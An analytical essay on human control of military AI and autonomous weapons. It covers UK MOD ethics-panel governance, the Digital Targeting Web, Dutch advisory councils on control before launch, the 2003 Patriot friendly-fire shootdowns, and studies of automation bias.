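The ministry set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021. The panel had 15 members when the policy came out in June 2022. Five were ministry officials or serving officers, including the chair, second permanent secretary Laurence Lee. The other members included the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, the Oxford international lawyer Dapo Akande and a senior engineer at the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. The panel also included Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, whereas France's ethics committee has had no such campaigner.

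The panel's influence is less clear. It could only advise on the principles, a framework for applying them and how decisions are made, according to terms of reference that Drone Wars UK obtained through a freedom of information request for *Military AI* (2023). The Ministry of Defence acknowledged in 2022 that the panel had not been involved in making its policies on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety. The experts therefore helped to write the five principles but not the annex on the weapons for which those principles matter most. By August 2023, Drone Wars UK judged that the panel had yet to make substantial progress on anything beyond the principles.

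The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record that officials at the May 2024 meeting wanted advice on how the army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were carrying out the new directive, not feedback on its text. This was a reasonable use of experts who had long asked for more attention to practice, but it gave them little chance to question the approval thresholds.

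The AI Ethics Advisory Panel met eleven times between 2021 and the end of 2025, with ten months between the last two meetings, although the Ministry of Defence describes it as meeting several times a year. The ministry's chief scientific adviser chaired the eleventh meeting, on 3 December 2025, in place of a senior colleague, and the ministry had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future. Members asked for more frequent meetings, and officials agreed to plan a regular schedule, according to the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025).

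At that meeting, Alexander Blanchard, Taddeo's co-author on definitions, spoke about software that supports targeting decisions. He argued that a false output from such software does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, so the main safeguard is users' ability to challenge, correct or ignore it. Members wanted the ministry to establish ways for people to disagree with the software's output. They also pointed out that if several AI systems each inform a small step before an attack, someone has to keep track of which systems contributed and who checked them. Some wanted more attention to the ethical risks of *not* using AI.

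The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on 13 November 2026 that the panel had not met since that December, and Drone Wars UK writes that the ministry has replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The new group's name no longer includes the word "ethics", though the group may prove as independent as the old one. While the panel was not meeting, the ministry was preparing to deliver the first parts of its largest targeting project.

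### The Digital Targeting Web

The ministry announced the Digital Targeting Web in May 2025. A month later, the government's Strategic Defence Review pledged more than £1 billion for it and described it as connecting "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" (weapons and other means of acting on a target). For example, a radar on a frigate might detect a missile launcher on the coast, software might combine the detection with a drone's video, and an officer at a headquarters might assign the target to an army rocket battery. People can already do this by telephone and chat message, but slowly.

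POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, stresses that the Digital Targeting Web will be a series of connected systems, not a single technology. It compares the project with DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield network, which the Ukrainian government credits with supporting up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. The first British version will be more modest. In *Military Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Pollard (2026) promised to digitise selected targeting processes during 2026. The government wants the web itself in 2027. Planners quoted in *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, say that by 2030 British forces should be able to sense, decide and act "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries".

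Drone Wars UK reports that the British Army has given 26 companies contracts under a framework to supply software for the "Decide" part of its ASGARD targeting project. The software supports decisions and does not fire weapons, but a network that connects it to weapons could send them a target before an officer has approved it.

The main ethical question about the web is how often it will wait. Slides released in November 2026 describe the design as "autonomous by default, human by exception", according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The phrase fits a change of mood among ministers. In May, Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but that forces must be able to do without one when necessary. Carns insisted that this was consistent with existing policy, and he was correct under the 2022 text, which accepts control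 through parameters alone. By September the country had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and its third defence secretary since the start of the summer, Wes Streeting, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026).

### Whether the design can meet the 2022 principles

The slogan on the slide may mean only that software moves data, merges duplicate reports and ranks targets automatically, while a person still approves every attack. That design could easily satisfy the policy if the approval was a real decision. The slogan may also mean that a target goes from sensor to weapon unless somebody intervenes. The policy does not forbid this either. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, though doing so could severely strain the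 law on responsibility and civilian protection.

The second version still conflicts with the 2022 policy in one respect. The ministry named human-machine teaming as its default and promised to consider the type of human control "carefully on a case-by-case basis". Under that policy, an officer who wants to remove the human check has to explain why the context allows it. A web that is autonomous by default shifts the burden to the officer who wants to add a check, who has to explain why the case is exceptional, probably with little time and with colleagues waiting for the shot.

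The design also requires a way to identify the exceptions. If the software does this, it will refer low-confidence cases and miss its high-confidence errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the web finds 400 possible targets in a day. It refers 20 to an officer and sends the other 380 to weapons. If one in a hundred of those 380 is a mistake, about four attacks a day will hit something that no person has looked at and should not have been on the list.

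Checking all 400 for ten minutes each would take 67 hours, or nine officers working eight-hour shifts. An army can spare nine officers for a shift, but the delay is a bigger problem. After ten minutes, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be almost seven kilometres away, while an ammunition depot will still be there. An incoming missile may justify an automatic response, a moving launcher a quick check and a depot a slow one. A single default for the whole web would ignore these differences, which "context-appropriate" involvement ought to reflect.

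Responsibility is also hard to assign. In the frigate example, the radar belongs to the navy, the rockets to the army and the software to neither. Under the 2022 principles, someone must own the risk of each element, and the duty holder must be able to exercise control in proportion to that risk. RUSI recommends giving the web's leaders more authority to align organisations and budgets. If they cannot yet do that, they probably could not stop a faulty target feed across three services within minutes.

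The approval procedure could miss the problem too. Joint Service Publication 936 requires a risk rating for each use of AI. A program that recognises vehicles and another that matches targets with weapons might each be rated a moderate risk, because each team expects a person later in the process to catch its errors. If the two programs are connected without that person, the combined risk is much higher. The directive tells teams to consider failures that spread from one system to another, but somebody has to rate the whole chain in its most autonomous mode and, if the rating is severe, send it to the second permanent secretary or a minister.

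The ministry could show with evidence that the web meets its principles. It would first need to establish which functions run by default, and in particular whether releasing a weapon is ever one of them. It could then test the web in exercises of realistic scale, as RUSI recommends, and use them to check ethical compliance as well as engineering. Testers could plant 100 false targets, such as ambulances that resemble army lorries, among the real ones. If the officers and the software together stopped 90, the true rate of stopping such targets would probably lie between about 82 and 95 per cent, and the team could use that range in its risk assessment instead of a guess. The testers should repeat the exercise at night and at wartime tempo, since a check that works at ten targets an hour may fail at a hundred.

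Once in service, the web could record how long each officer looked at a target, what evidence was on the screen and how often officers rejected a proposal. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the software was excellent or that the officers had stopped checking, and the only way to find out which is to plant errors and see whether officers catch them. Most of these records would have to stay secret. But an enemy would learn very little from the overall risk rating, the office that approved it and the categories of target that always require a person, and Parliament needs this information to judge whether human involvement is appropriate.

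## The Netherlands: two advisory councils on control before launch

British policy accepts that people can control a weapon through limits they set before it operates, but the ministry gives little argument for this view. Two Dutch advisory bodies had argued for it in detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) advises the Dutch government and parliament on foreign policy and defence, and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV) advises on international law. They concluded that people can have meaningful control over an attack that nobody can stop once it has begun. They revised their advice in 2021, and the government replied both times.

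### A weapon that nobody can call back

The councils define an autonomous weapon as one that "without human intervention, selects and engages targets matching certain predefined criteria". The definition also requires that a person decided to deploy the weapon knowing that the attack, "once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". The Harpy meets this definition. The Goalkeeper, a Dutch naval gun much like the Phalanx, does not, because its crew can intervene. The councils admit that the crew may manage to switch the gun off only after it has hit the wrong target.

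In 2015 the councils used "fully autonomous" to mean a weapon that acts on rules it has learned or made itself and runs the whole targeting process, from choosing the military objective to choosing the time and place of attack. They thought it unlikely that anyone would develop such a weapon in the next few decades, and could not see why a state would want to.

### The argument from the wider loop

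Writers on autonomous weapons often ask whether a person is "in the loop", meaning the process of deciding on an attack. The AIV and CAVV distinguish two loops. The narrow loop contains only the selection and engagement of a particular target. The wider loop is NATO's entire targeting process, from the commander's objective to the assessment of the result. A Harpy's crew is outside the narrow loop but inside the wider one. The councils' argument runs roughly as follows:

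1. An autonomous weapon makes no decisions. It applies rules that people wrote to the signals its sensors pick up.
2. Before launch, people choose the type of target, the weapon, the area and the time. These choices largely determine whether the attack will be lawful.
3. Control has never required a perfect view of the target or the power to stop an attack. Armies have fought without either since the invention of the catapult.
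4. A well-informed commander can foresee what the weapon might do, without knowing exactly which target it will hit, and can decide not to launch it if too much is uncertain.
5. The commander who launches it is accountable for that decision.

The councils conclude that people can exercise meaningful control before launch. They also adopt three conditions from the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. First, people must make conscious, informed decisions. Second, they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. Third, the weapon must be tested realistically and the people properly trained.

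The claim that the weapon makes no decisions is of limited help, because even if people wrote every rule, the weapon may apply one to something they never thought of. The catapult is a good argument against requiring control until impact in every case, but its stone lands within seconds, roughly where the crew aimed it. Whether control before launch is enough therefore depends mostly on what the commander can foresee, which depends on where the weapon is going and for how long.

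### A warship on the open sea

Suppose a patrol aircraft tells a frigate's captain that an enemy warship is 150 kilometres away. The captain fires a missile that flies at 300 metres per second and will attack any ship of that class inside a set circle. Nobody can recall the missile, which arrives a little over eight minutes later.

In that time a warship at 30 knots can travel 7.7 kilometres, so the captain draws a circle of that radius around its position. A merchant ship at 20 knots can travel 5.1 kilometres. If the aircraft sees no other vessel within 13 kilometres of the warship, no merchant ship can be inside the circle when the missile arrives.

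The captain can therefore decide nearly everything before launch. The warship is unlikely to surrender in the sixth minute, and testing can reduce the risk that a fault sends the missile outside the circle. A communication link to the missile would add a little protection, but the enemy could jam it. The councils likewise expect that attacks on the high seas, under water, in the air or in sparsely populated areas will generally comply with humanitarian law.

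### The same software over a town

Suppose an army puts the same kind of software into a munition that circles over a town for four hours, looking for army lorries, which it recognises by their heat and shape. Again, nobody can call it back. The councils cite a warning from the British campaign group Article 36 that such a weapon might attack a school bus.

Suppose 500 civilian vehicles pass under the weapon's sensors each hour and the software mistakes one in 5,000 for an army lorry. If no real army lorry appears first, the chance of an attack on a civilian vehicle is about 2 per cent after ten minutes, 10 per cent after an hour and 33 per cent after four hours. The software's error rate stays the same, but the risk rises because the commander has let it scan more vehicles.

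A correct identification can also lead to an unlawful attack. An army lorry parked alone at nine o'clock may be beside a clinic at noon. The AIV and CAVV did not expect any weapon to be able to weigh civilian harm against military advantage within ten years, at least in most situations. They also doubted that a machine could tell a fighter from a civilian firing a gun into the air at a wedding. The commander would therefore have to make these judgements at nine o'clock, for every street the lorry might be in until one o'clock.

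The councils would not allow this flight over the town, because they permit autonomous weapons only where it is "almost certain" that the attack will not break humanitarian law. The example therefore doesn't refute their argument, but it shows how much the argument depends on the assumption, which they never state as a separate premise, that what the commander knows at launch will still be true at impact in every respect that matters. At sea that knowledge will stay accurate for the eight minutes, but over the town it may be out of date before the munition has completed its first circle.

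A commander could make the second case more like the first by closing one road, confining the munition to it and limiting the flight to ten minutes. The councils list the factors that matter, including the length of the flight, the size of the area, the breadth of the target description and the number of people and objects that might match it, but they set no maximum for any of them.

### What the commander risks

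The AIV and CAVV hold that accountability for an autonomous weapon's mistakes shifts earlier, to the commander who decides on deployment and perhaps to the soldier who activates the weapon. They were replying to campaigners who had argued that nobody would be accountable. They think that the time between activation and attack calls for more restraint, and that it does not excuse a commander who says the outcome was unforeseeable.

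Under Dutch criminal law, a commander can be liable for a war crime after knowingly accepting a substantial risk of it. Sending the lorry-hunting munition, designed for open country, over a town could meet that test. The councils acknowledge that, on the prevailing reading of the Rome Statute, recklessness is not enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court. They respond that every national legal system has some version of the Dutch rule. Those national rules help only if the commander's own state is willing to prosecute.

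It is also difficult to prove that an attack was unlawful. The councils quote a former UN investigator's complaint that the designers of unmanned weapons had not made them store the information needed to investigate such an attack. They suggest a recorder that sends its data to a database.

### Critics who want control to last longer

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers that wants a ban, demanded in 2014 that a commander have full awareness of the target area, be able to react to any change since the planning, and have a means to suspend or abort the attack quickly. The warship missile meets none of these conditions. Neither does a German torpedo from the Second World War that the councils describe, which switched on its microphones after 400 metres and steered towards the sound of a propeller. Forbidding both weapons is hard to defend on humanitarian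 grounds if no civilians are near. ICRAC's demand is much more persuasive for the munition over the town, because an operator who saw a bus in its path could save the passengers.

Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015) starts from a slightly different requirement, meaningful human control "over individual attacks". The missile could meet it, since one launch leads to one attack on one ship. Whether the munition meets it depends on what counts as an attack. If the whole four-hour flight is a single attack, the commander controlled it by approving the launch. That reading would make the requirement meaningless. It also fits badly with a rule the councils describe, which forbids treating an area as one military target when it holds only a few scattered targets among civilians.

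In a working paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call the Dutch "wider loop" approach overly permissive and "largely unhelpful" because it places control with commanders at the planning stage. They also argue that governments, scholars and campaigners keep looking for one formula to cover every weapon and every use, and end up with one that is too loose or too strict. Their criticism of the phrase "control in the wider loop" is fair, since it describes the missile and the munition equally well, but it is less fair to the councils' advice as a whole, because their legal test separates the two. A ministry could still easily adopt the phrase without the test.

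### What the councils changed in 2021

The councils had recommended a review after five years. The government requested one in June 2020, citing rapid advances in robotics and AI and new insights from the international talks (AIV, *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems*, 2020). In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021), the AIV and CAVV urged the government to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons and further rules for partially autonomous ones, which they call semi-autonomous. They also wanted the Netherlands to buy and help develop semi-autonomous weapons.

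In 2015 the councils rejected both a ban and a moratorium (a temporary halt), partly because only five states supported either. They also saw no need for new legislation on meaningful human control. By 2021, they observed, many more states and armed groups were working on such weapons, rivalry between the great powers had grown, and members of the Dutch parliament were asking for rules. Humanitarian law had not changed, and the councils described a ban as making explicit what that law already implies.

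The councils still opposed a moratorium because much of the technology is civilian and hard to halt. This is awkward because the ban they wanted would cover development as well as use, and they had raised the same objection to a ban in 2015. An inspector would find forbidden software no easier to recognise under a permanent ban than under a moratorium.

The larger problem is the scope of the ban. The councils kept their old definition of an autonomous weapon but replaced the language of people being in, on or beyond the loop with a five-level scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who had criticised the councils in 2019, had developed the scale from the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the fifth level, a weapon selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, with no further human involvement. The councils call such a weapon fully autonomous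 and incompatible with humanitarian law.

The Harpy works this way, yet the AIV and CAVV list it among the partially autonomous weapons, which can be lawful. Elsewhere they describe the forbidden weapons as ones that learn their own rules and attack without human involvement "or without the possibility of human intervention". This ban could cover only self-taught weapons, which would exclude the warship missile, or it could cover any weapon that nobody can stop, which would overturn the argument of 2015. The councils probably did not intend the broader reading, because they also write that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the process people should exercise control.

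Part of the confusion comes from a French source. The councils took the category of partially autonomous weapons from Jeangène Vilmer's article but misunderstood it as excluding weapons that can start using lethal force without human intervention. Pribetich later made much the same mistake.

The councils' most useful addition is their possible criteria for regulation. Extensive autonomy may be acceptable for defence against incoming missiles but is harder to justify against people. It is acceptable only for a limited time, in a limited area and against clearly defined targets. States should restrict it where many civilians are present. Designers should make the weapon deactivate itself if it malfunctions or exceeds its planned operating time or area. Operators should be able to monitor it remotely so they can intervene.

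The munition over the town does badly on nearly every criterion in this list. The missile does well on all of them except remote monitoring. If remote monitoring is compulsory, even the missile, the clearest case for control before launch, fails. The councils do not say how to weigh the criteria against each other. They accept attacks on combatants by partially autonomous weapons under meaningful control. They knew that the ICRC opposed such attacks, and answered that in some scenarios the risk to civilians would be minimal.

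The councils also proposed that governments consider strict liability, under which a state would pay for damage from a technical failure even if nobody had been careless. Space law already contains such a rule, but applying it to autonomous weapons would require a new treaty. Strict liability suits control before launch particularly well. If a captain checks the sea properly and a faulty sensor sends the missile into a ferry, there may be no one to punish, but the victims' families would still receive compensation.

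### The government's replies

In its reply to the first report, the Dutch government repeated the councils' condition that autonomous weapons need meaningful human control within the wider loop. Its foreign and defence ministries were already funding doctoral research on the concept at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam.

The reply to the second report is more substantial. In the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), a letter to parliament dated 17 June, ministers fully accepted the recommendation to seek a ban. The Netherlands had long been among the states that wanted existing law clarified but would not commit to a prohibition. The ministers warned that too broad a definition could cover the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, while too narrow a one would have little effect, but they proposed no definition of their own. They also wanted the armed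 forces to be able to study fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use, much as the French committee does.

The ministers also declined to define meaningful human control, because the necessary degree depends on the situation. Defence against a missile on the open sea, they wrote, calls for different limits from chaotic fighting in a densely populated area. They called the councils' criteria good starting points. Their position is sensible, but a planner cannot learn from the letter whether a munition may circle for ten minutes or four hours. *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary published by the European Society of International Law, describes the requirement of meaningful human control as "little more than an empty box" until someone specifies what people must do.

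A change of wording may matter more. In 2015 the councils preferred "control" to "judgment", reasoning that control always includes judgment but judgment can exist without control. In 2022 the ministers took a position close to the American one. They wrote that meaningful human control is really about human judgment when a weapon is used, and made preserving that judgment the core aim of a ban.

The government was more cautious than its advisers on other points. It promised to explore state liability further. It rejected compulsory full publication of legal reviews, citing state security and commercial secrets, although the Dutch review committee already publishes its advice online without sensitive details. It agreed to look into giving that committee a statutory basis.

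The government said it would use the 2021 report and its own reply as the starting point for further policy. In 2025 and 2026 a Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the expert group on these weapons in Geneva. A chair has to find wording other governments can accept, so the group's drafts from those years are not statements of Dutch policy. The 2022 letter is a better guide to what the Netherlands wants, though it leaves later ministers much room to interpret its main terms.

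### After release, in the Netherlands and France

Under the Dutch advice of 2015, a commander has almost no duties between launch and impact. After impact, people should establish what the weapon hit and report it to a command centre. The French opinion also requires command to evaluate the weapon's lethal actions during the mission and approve any departure from the employment framework.

If the first of several munitions over the town hit a bus, the difference between the French and Dutch positions could save lives, provided the radio link worked. Without a link, a French commander can do no more than a Dutch one. The Dutch councils' 2021 criteria on monitoring and intervention are in line with the French position, but they are proposals for future rules.

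## The 2003 Patriot shootings and experiments on human supervision

Most of the national principles rely on a person who can notice a machine's mistake and stop it in time. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system had the authority and the controls to intervene, but Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing all three people on board.

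### A Tornado on its way home

On the night of 22 to 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the coded signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself (IFF, "identification friend or foe") and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

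The software recognised such missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The lack of an IFF reply was also one of the criteria, so when the crew queried the aircraft and got no answer, they learned little that the software had not already used.

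The Tornado's IFF most likely failed to respond because it had lost power, which could happen without any warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry believed that such a picture would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly. The planners of the route back to base had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

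According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied both accidents at a general's request, puts the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may start from different moments, such as the first radar contact and the appearance of the missile symbol, but neither source explains the difference. The crew could have asked the neighbouring battery what it saw if they had a minute, but with less than ten seconds they could have done little more than read the screen.

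### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they tried to get it by leaving batteries in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless a person stops it, while crews kept the launchers on standby, which prevented the launchers from firing.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order resulted in a launch. The interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

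US Central Command, which ran the campaign, gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and the headquarters each mistook White's aircraft for a missile, and each report made the others "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The headquarters then ordered two launches. The accounts differ on whether anyone at headquarters meant to fire, but in both, people had a chance to reject the false classification and did not.

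The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a single source of interference can mislead several radars at once. If three radars each produce a false track once in a thousand cases, all three will be wrong together only once in a billion cases, but only if their errors are independent. The standby rule had a similar weakness, because it added a human decision but gave the person making it no new information about the target.

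### Responsibility and changes

The American military disciplined nobody for either accident. Central Command concluded that the crew who shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). After the second accident, an army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it thought there had been enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, and Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

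Hawley traces both accidents to decisions other people had made years earlier. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated at much lower altitudes, where objects were easier to confuse. Operational tests had revealed classification errors, but Hawley found that the crews' training never covered them.

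Hawley has a stake in this account because he warned the army about automatic mode in 1992. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached similar conclusions. It found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the encrypted IFF had already performed poorly in many exercises. The French committee's map of responsibilities would have helped here by naming the people who set the classification criteria and approved the training.

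In Britain, the senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radio for battalion headquarters and better classification software among the American changes. The army also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications.

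The most drastic change came straight after the second accident, when the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in the campaign. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles either, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened the defence against them. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place, and that crews still made errors like those of 2003 when a test departed from its script.

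### How many seconds a veto has

If a radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying straight towards it at Mach 5 (about 1,700 metres per second at sea level), the missile will arrive in just under 18 seconds.

The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose they have to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away. It reaches that distance 14.7 seconds after detection, and their interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there, so they must launch within 9.7 seconds. If the software takes 4 seconds to establish a track and classify it, 5.7 seconds remain for a person to see the symbol, judge it and veto the launch. Someone who takes 2 seconds to notice the symbol and 1 second to press the button has less than 3 seconds to think.

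A longer detection range helps much more than a quicker operator. If the radar detects the same missile at 60 kilometres, the crew has about 23 seconds to decide instead of 5.7, which is long enough to check a second sensor but probably not to telephone anyone. A rule requiring a one-minute check would make the defence useless at either range. But by the British account, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, and the speed of a Mach 5 missile does not justify a quick decision about a slower object.

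### Why most alarms can be false

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one.

Suppose the software recognises every hostile missile and mistakes only one friendly sortie in a thousand for a missile. It will raise nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so 82 per cent of its alarms will be false. For true alarms to outnumber false ones, it would have to misclassify fewer than one sortie in about 4,600. In practice the task was even harder, because several batteries could see the same aircraft. The board estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

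The actual record was better than this example. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. But that figure counts only launches, so it leaves out any false alarms that crews rejected.

A working IFF that identified 99 in 100 of the wrongly classified aircraft as friendly would reduce the 41 false alarms to fewer than one. But it cannot help an aircraft whose transponder has failed. Under these conditions, crews should have doubted an alarm until independent evidence supported it, although the army had trained them to do the opposite.

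### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine misses. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested the first of these errors on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

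People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with some background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. The researchers conclude that people who know a little about AI trust it too much.

However, changing an answer can be reasonable. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft right, and would have got 50 per cent by guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to follow an adviser, especially one described as extensively tested. The Patriot crews were in a similar position, since they could not see the aircraft and had little information with which to check the symbol on the screen.

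Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. The totals behind those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model predicts rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

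Training may explain the cadets' result, but the study cannot establish that, because the cadets had volunteered, did better in practice (77 per cent right against 52 for the public), and took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common. The study still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores and background in AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description hardly affected the public.

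Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. This finding is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, and to count cadets who kept a correct answer as having rejected correct advice. Each cadet judged five easier aircraft, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with advice on these aircraft, which is close to the 516 in the analysis.

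In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, and found that participants reversed their judgements when a robot disagreed at random. By contrast, participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, often questioned the robot's moral understanding, and none reported following it blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a count of decisions, because people may not notice or admit that they have deferred to a machine. People may also resist a machine's moral advice but accept its identification of an aircraft.

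*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four that showed no bias all tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work, and those of the nine that did the same found much weaker effects. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check carefully, so results from the public may exaggerate automation bias among soldiers. But the Patriot crews were professionals with strong reasons to be careful, and they still accepted the false classifications.

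None of these experiments reproduces a night shift at a radar screen. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and its participants knew they would have to make a decision. Because they received advice in nearly every round, the survey could not measure how often people miss something that the machine fails to report.

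### When people make the mistake

People also misidentify targets on their own. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Hawley cites the same disaster as an early warning about people supervising automated weapons. The two readings are compatible, because a crew that understands its system poorly may reject a correct output as easily as accept a false one.

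In Iraq in 2003, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt. In March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a crewed fighter is suspected. If so, the person who made the mistake was able to look at the aircraft before firing.

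These cases show that human judgement is fallible, but they do not show whether people or machines make more mistakes. Comparing them would require both to classify the same objects under the same conditions. The Patriot record does not provide this comparison, because nobody knows how crews without the software would have judged the same radar tracks, or how many of the nine ballistic missiles they would have stopped.

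Whether a human veto does more good than harm also depends on what share of the alarms are false. Suppose a crew rejects 90 per cent of false alarms but also mistakenly rejects 10 per cent of true ones. With the 41 false and nine true alarms from the earlier example, the crew would fire at about four friendly aircraft instead of 41 and let about one missile through. In a massed attack with 90 missiles and one false alarm, the same crew would probably save one aircraft but let about nine missiles through.

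Hawley gives a different reason for accepting near-autonomous operation against massed attacks. Such attacks could overwhelm operators who tried to control each engagement closely. Both arguments support the American exemption for supervised defensive weapons, but the exemption applies however many friendly aircraft are nearby. A Patriot battery in Iraq could therefore have met its terms while thousands of friendly aircraft were flying.

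### Which safeguards the evidence supports

The accidents most strongly support giving operators independent information. A working data link or a second IFF code could have given the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado information missing from their own screen. Extra time also helps when it brings new information, since the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have corrected the classification. More time to look at unchanged data is less promising. Horowitz and Kahn's participants followed AI advice more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds changed both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the study does not show how much a few more seconds would help.

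The arithmetic of false alarms leads to a slower default, under which a weapon waits for approval unless a massed attack is under way. The Defense Science Board considered the same ratio and recommended more operator control. But as the standby rule shows, a slower default can fail if an order to get ready can also launch a missile, so approval to fire has to be a separate act. No experiment described here has compared the two defaults with trained crews, so the size of the benefit is still an assumption.

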